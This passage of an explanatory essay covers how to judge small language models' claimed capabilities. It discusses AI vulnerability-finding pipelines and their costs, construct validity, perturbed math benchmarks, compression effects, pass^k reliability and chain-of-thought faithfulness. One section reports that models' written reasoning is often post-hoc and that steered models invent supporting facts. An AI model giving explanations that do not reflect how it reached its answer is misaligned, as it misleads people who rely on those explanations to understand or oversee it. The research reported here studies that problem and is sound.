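| Claude Opus | 16 | 1 of 18 attempts |
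| Kimi K2 | 21 | 0 of 18 attempts |

The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives looks like that of a 2025 version. Kimi K2 had recognized the FreeBSD flaw in every repeated run by Fort. When it was given the files instead of the function, it missed the flaw in all three attempts, although it submitted more reports than either of the other two models.

Most of the 53 reports gave plausible theories about the wrong part of the file. David and Gervais therefore ask researchers to publish, along with their successes, how many attempts the system made, how many reports it produced, how many were wrong and what the search cost. They also recommend including repaired files, which their own test lacked.

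By September 2026, *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) offered a test with both whole codebases and repaired copies. It uses 500 real flaws from 290 software projects. A model gets a general description of a type of weakness and can run up to 15 commands to look through the project, then has to name the files that contain the flaw. In a separate run, it gets the project as it was just after the repair and should report nothing.

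For the first task, the benchmark uses a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of named files that are correct) with recall (the share of affected files that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model names four files and one is among the two affected, its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.33. These are some of the results:

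| Model | Parameters | F1 on flawed projects | Repaired projects with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | undisclosed | 0.229 | 27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 3B | 0.223 | 3.4% |
| Antares-1B | 1B | 0.209 | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 0.070 | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.069 | 72.0% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 1B | 0.000 | 100.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B recognized the FreeBSD flaw every time in Fort's tests, but they rarely found the right files in a whole project. The Antares models, which were specially trained for this task, are much better evidence for small models. Antares-1B locates flaws almost as well as GPT-5.5. But it also reports a flaw in more than 99% of repaired projects, so its output doesn't help determine whether a project has a flaw. Granite-4.0-1B never reports anything, so it makes no false reports on repaired projects.

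The last column is only a rough measure of judgment. A model gets credit for a repaired project even if it runs out of commands without answering. A project may also contain another flaw of the same type that nobody has recorded, so a report counted as a false alarm could be correct.

### AISLE's full pipeline

Fort answered the critics by building the missing search. *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple program that goes through every file in a codebase, so the models don't choose where to look. For each file, one call to a cheap model writes a security briefing, another looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to reject each finding, with the help of text searches across the codebase.

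He first tried it on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Across six models with three runs each, the pipeline detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about it in only one of 18. Three open models appeared both here and in the earlier test, which allows a closer comparison:

| GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B combined | Flaw detected | False alarms after repair |
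|---|---|---|
| Function alone, single reply | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, full pipeline | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The pipeline seems to have made the models more selective but also more likely to miss the flaw, though the numbers are small. Both the task and the system changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which caused the misses. The false-alarm count also covers only reports of this flaw, so it would leave out anything else the pipeline wrongly reported in the same file.

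Fort then ran the program on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. He ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, previously unreported bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time he published. Model calls cost less than $100 for the whole project, which included a scan of OpenBSD.

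This answers the charge that cheap models can only recognize a flaw when someone points to it, but it doesn't show that they could have replaced Mythos. Fort argues that a scan of any folder containing the flawed FreeBSD file would have detected the flaw. But only 40 of the hundreds of findings would fit on a review list, and he doesn't say where this one would have ranked. His published tests of the pipeline on known flaws don't include the OpenBSD one, and he says the pipeline would probably miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's main system has found. The review also took human judgment and possibly stronger models, and the $100 doesn't include their cost.

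Fort himself concludes that the system matters more than the model. If he is right, his results are good news for anyone who wants to find flaws cheaply, but they can't be evidence that a small model by itself has Mythos's capability.

### Equal budgets

The same question applies to Anthropic's result, which also came from a system that included a thousand runs, a ranking of files and a final check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but that the evidence is less clear for finding them. Participating companies reported far more flaws after the release, but they were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws lies more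 in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

Carlini and colleagues did make one comparison in which little besides the model changed. They ran Mythos and the older Claude Opus 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded each run's worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos reached the highest level ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. Because the programs and the number of runs were the same, most of that difference must come from the model.

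Nobody has published the equivalent for small models, which would need at least four results on the same set of flawed and repaired codebases:

| | Single prompt | Full search system |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | A | B |
| Mythos | C | D |

B − A measures what the system adds to the small model, and D − B measures what Mythos adds over the small model when both have the system. The argument so far has mostly relied on comparing A, with the function already chosen, with D.

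The evaluator would also have to decide whether to give the two models the same number of runs or the same budget. Fort estimates that GPT-OSS-20B costs about 800 times less per token than Mythos, so these are very different tests. Equal runs are better for comparing what the models can do in one attempt, while equal budgets are better for judging what an attacker or a defender could achieve. That budget should include the work of checking the reports, because a model that gets 800 times as many attempts will also produce many more false alarms.

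## Does the capability hold when the questions change?

Even when a score is due to the model alone, it only counts correct answers to particular questions, but the accompanying announcement is usually about a skill, such as mathematical reasoning. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, which they cannot measure directly as they can height. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure.

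For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The paper treats a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a scoring method, and finally a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

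A benchmark can fail at any step from defining what it measures to comparing results. Most of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. They also point out that AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because contestants can't use calculators, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

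### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

A simple way to test the last link is to change the questions slightly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's two-part test, since a new number should change the answer and a new name should not.

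They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the scores, in per cent:

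| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Some of their results support this better than others. Extra conditions make a problem harder, so a lower score after conditions are added doesn't by itself show that a model was relying on familiar questions.

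The drop with new names and numbers is small enough that it could be due to chance. Phi-3-mini's scores on the 50 sets of new questions had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Its score on the original questions was about 1.5 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which would happen by luck about 7% of the time.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticized their analysis and favored a test that treats both scores as estimates. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under that test. They also report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical new set. Luck could still explain this, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to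 have easier numbers, all the models would benefit.

The originals did have smaller numbers, according to Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They measured the load of numbers in a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where n runs over the whole numbers written as digits. A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4.

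Researchers re-tested 20 of the open models, all with under 30 billion parameters, using an analysis that lets each question template have its own difficulty. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the original and new questions, and that fell to four after the researchers accounted for the larger numbers in the new questions.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's problem disappeared when it wrote a program for a computer to run, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b did better when it first listed the quantities in the question. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B lost accuracy only with the original style of worked examples, and Długosz and colleagues think these two were repeating learned patterns.

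Eight significant results out of 20 is well above the one we would expect by chance, and a drop that isn't significant may still be real. Some small models of 2024 probably relied on familiar questions, but the experiment doesn't show that all of them did, let alone that none could reason.

Adding irrelevant clauses to the questions cut Phi-3-mini's score from 80.7 to 18.0, a drop too large to be chance. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test these results. The wording may explain part of the drop, since a person might also wonder why a question mentions that some kiwis are small and leave those out of the count. When testers kept only clauses that could not plausibly affect the answer, GPT-4o and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, each lost at most two points.

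Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the errors of the small models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave these models eight worked examples, each with a clause of this kind that the solution did not use. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

### Robustness after compression

Small models can also be compressed versions of larger ones. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Pruning sets some parameters to zero, and developers often follow it with distillation to repair the damage. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *ThinkSLM*, tested 72 small and compressed models on 17 benchmarks. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, gives these scores:

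| Model | GSM8K | Altered GSM8K (GSM-Plus) | Intermediate reasoning (MR-GSM8K) | Sorting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 68.3 | 11.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 51.9 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4 | 82.7 | 55.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, quantized to 8 bits | 95.7 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 87.4 |

On the altered questions, the 3B and 8B models lost about a fifth of their original scores, and the 32B model lost about an eighth. These models date from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

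Quantization made almost no difference to the 32B model. Quantizing a larger model can also be a better way to save memory than choosing a smaller one. A 14B Qwen2.5 model quantized to 4 bits scored 94.7 on GSM8K and 69.6 on sorting, compared with 91.8 and 57.7 for an uncompressed 7B model. The quantized 14B model used about a third as much graphics memory as the 7B model.

Pruning did far more harm than a reader could tell from the GSM8K scores alone. Srivastava and colleagues report that the repair stage mostly used GSM8K, so the pruned models had been trained for that test. On science and common-sense questions, they often produced nonsense unrelated to the question. Someone who saw only the score of 51.9 might think the pruned Llama was weaker but still worked.

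We can infer little from these results about the kind of distillation that produced VibeThinker-3B, because distillation here served mainly to repair pruned models. The table also has no control that separates the effect of distillation from that of pruning.

### Getting it right every time

A model that is right on 90% of attempts sounds dependable. If it has that success rate on a particular question and its attempts are independent, the chance that it gets five in a row right is

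0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A model that averages 90% over many questions could be steadier than we would expect from that average. If it always solves nine questions out of ten and never solves the tenth, it gets five attempts in a row right on 90% of the questions.

Evaluators measure this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts are correct. It is the opposite extreme from pass@k, which needs only one success. If c of n attempts at a question were correct, the estimate is

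pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With five correct attempts out of six, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%.

Google researchers built a benchmark around this measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 simple questions and three variations on each, 544 in total. The variations rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. More than half the questions include an image. People answered 90.8% of the 136 starting questions correctly, typically in about a minute.

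The researchers made six attempts at every question with each of 18 models. The table includes two of the strongest models and the smallest commercial one from each of three companies. The companies don't publish parameter counts, so the last three may be larger than the small models discussed so far. Scores are in per cent:

| Model | One attempt | Four out of four on one question | All 16 (four on each version) | All 16, mathematical and symbolic tasks |
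|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 97.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 41.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 46.5 |

The smallest models look much further behind when they must get every attempt right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 29 points when scored on one attempt and by 74 points when all 16 must be correct. Pictures cause much of the difficulty, but the last column also shows large gaps on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

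Getting at least one of 16 attempts right is too generous a test of ability, because the attempts cover four different questions, and a model that always solves one version and never solves the other three would pass. Kelly and colleagues rely on this test when they conclude that the leading models, which nearly always pass it, rarely fail for lack of ability. Flash-Lite scores 98.8% on the test, but with four attempts at a single question it succeeds only 83.6% of the time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-attempt test came from questions that a model failed every time.

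When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions in a group, it usually had trouble with only one. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed a version that the researchers had checked for consistent logic, but they rarely failed the other three. A change that people consider trivial can evidently make a question much harder for models.

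The researchers kept only questions and variations that at least one model had got wrong, so the benchmark doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. It is better evidence of how far a score on one attempt can overstate reliability.

VibeThinker-3B's developers made 64 attempts at each AIME26 problem, so they could calculate pass^5 without running the model again. The published average of 94.3% shows only that pass^5 is between about 75% and 94%, depending on how evenly the successes are spread over the problems.

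### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Kelly and colleagues also found 132 wrong answers in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A model can also give the right answer even when its written reasoning played no part in producing it.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically. CoT-Pass@k is meant to check whether those steps are correct. Correct steps may still be unnecessary if the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote them, so researchers change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

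Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models of 1.5B to 9B parameters on four kinds of two-choice questions, such as whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In another, they changed it to include a mistake that pointed to the wrong answer.

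Without the reasoning, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of its answers to questions about sports. Misleading reasoning had a stronger effect. On anachronisms, it made every model change more than half of its answers, although the models had hardly needed the reasoning. A model can therefore follow wrong written reasoning even when it doesn't need written reasoning to reach the right answer.

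Cox and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states just before the reasoning began. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
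| Anachronisms | 78.8% | 78.8% | 0.996 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 88.0% | 86.6% | 0.998 |
| Plausible statements about sports | 69.8% | 81.0% | 0.903 |
| Logical deduction | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |

On the first two tasks, the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote anything, and the reasoning did not help. On logical deduction, the answer was much harder to predict in advance, and reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points.

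To check whether the probes had found something the models use, the researchers pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, including one that wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

The deletion test probably understates how much the reasoning mattered. A model that has to guess between two options without its reasoning will still pick its original answer half the time. If 20% of the answers changed, as many as 40% could have depended on the reasoning. With only 50 responses per combination, the 20% figure also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

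The same pattern may not hold for competition mathematics, where a model is unlikely to know the answer before it starts. In a different intervention, Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought. Sometimes the first 20% was enough for the weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed. Even the 0.6B version of Qwen3 improved with reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters for these problems, although the borrowed part may have contained the hardest idea in the solution.

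Bachmann and colleagues also warn against dismissing steps that don't raise the chance of success. For example, a model may need to do a long multiplication even though the step leaves that chance unchanged because the model always gets it right.

An evaluator could take the AIME problems that VibeThinker-3B answered correctly, delete its reasoning, and ask it to give the answer immediately. Lucky guesses would be rare with 1,000 possible answers, so the result would be much easier to interpret than one from two-choice questions.

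If the answers stayed correct, the model would still have some capability. A model that spots an anachronism immediately and then writes an irrelevant explanation can recognize anachronisms, which may be all a user needs. But its developer couldn't claim that it works out the answer by reasoning about dates. That difference matters in unfamiliar cases, where recognition may fail but a sound method should still work. It also matters to anyone who reads the explanation to learn why the model chose its answer.

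A model that appears to have a hidden capability may only have memorized the answers. Testing it on newly generated problems, such as those in RandomCalculation, can rule out memorization, but doesn't show whether the model needed to write out its steps.

### How far does a skill have to transfer?

Measurement theory has two standards for deciding whether a set of tests measures the same skill. Convergent validity means that different tests of the skill give similar results. Discriminant validity means that these tests agree less with tests of other skills than with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both standards to language models. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

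Even with such agreement across many models, the name may not fit a particular one, because heavy practice on one kind of test can raise a model's score on that kind but hardly on others. This may explain the gap between VibeThinker-3B's scores on AIME26 and GPQA-Diamond.

There is no fixed threshold for how far success must transfer to new questions before it counts as a skill. A reasonable rule is to name the capability only as broadly as the kinds of changes the model has handled. Success on one year's AIME supports a claim about that exam, and success on new contests with similar problems supports a claim about "contest mathematics". Before claiming "mathematical reasoning", the evaluator should add problems with awkward numbers, irrelevant details and unfamiliar formats. A claim about "reasoning" would also require tests outside mathematics.

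Training a model on one kind of problem may not help it with closely related ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 word problems with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two extra conditions, so it would be wrong to claim that it had become better at word problems in general.

A narrow capability can still be real, because models don't always find the same tasks easy that people do. Kelly and colleagues compared accuracy across 19 kinds of simple question and found that models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures. People who insist on broad transfer usually reason from human abilities, and expect a model that can do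 one task to manage another that seems easier. The same reasoning would let us conclude from people's mistakes on logical deduction that they can't deduce anything.

A capability should at least hold when the questions change in ways that don't affect the task as the developer describes it. A model sold for contest mathematics doesn't have to know chemistry, but it should solve the same problem on most attempts when the names change. A capability this narrow is enough for some purposes. A student who wants help with contest problems doesn't need the model to be good at anything else. An assessor worried about one dangerous skill still has to take it seriously, even if the model has no others.
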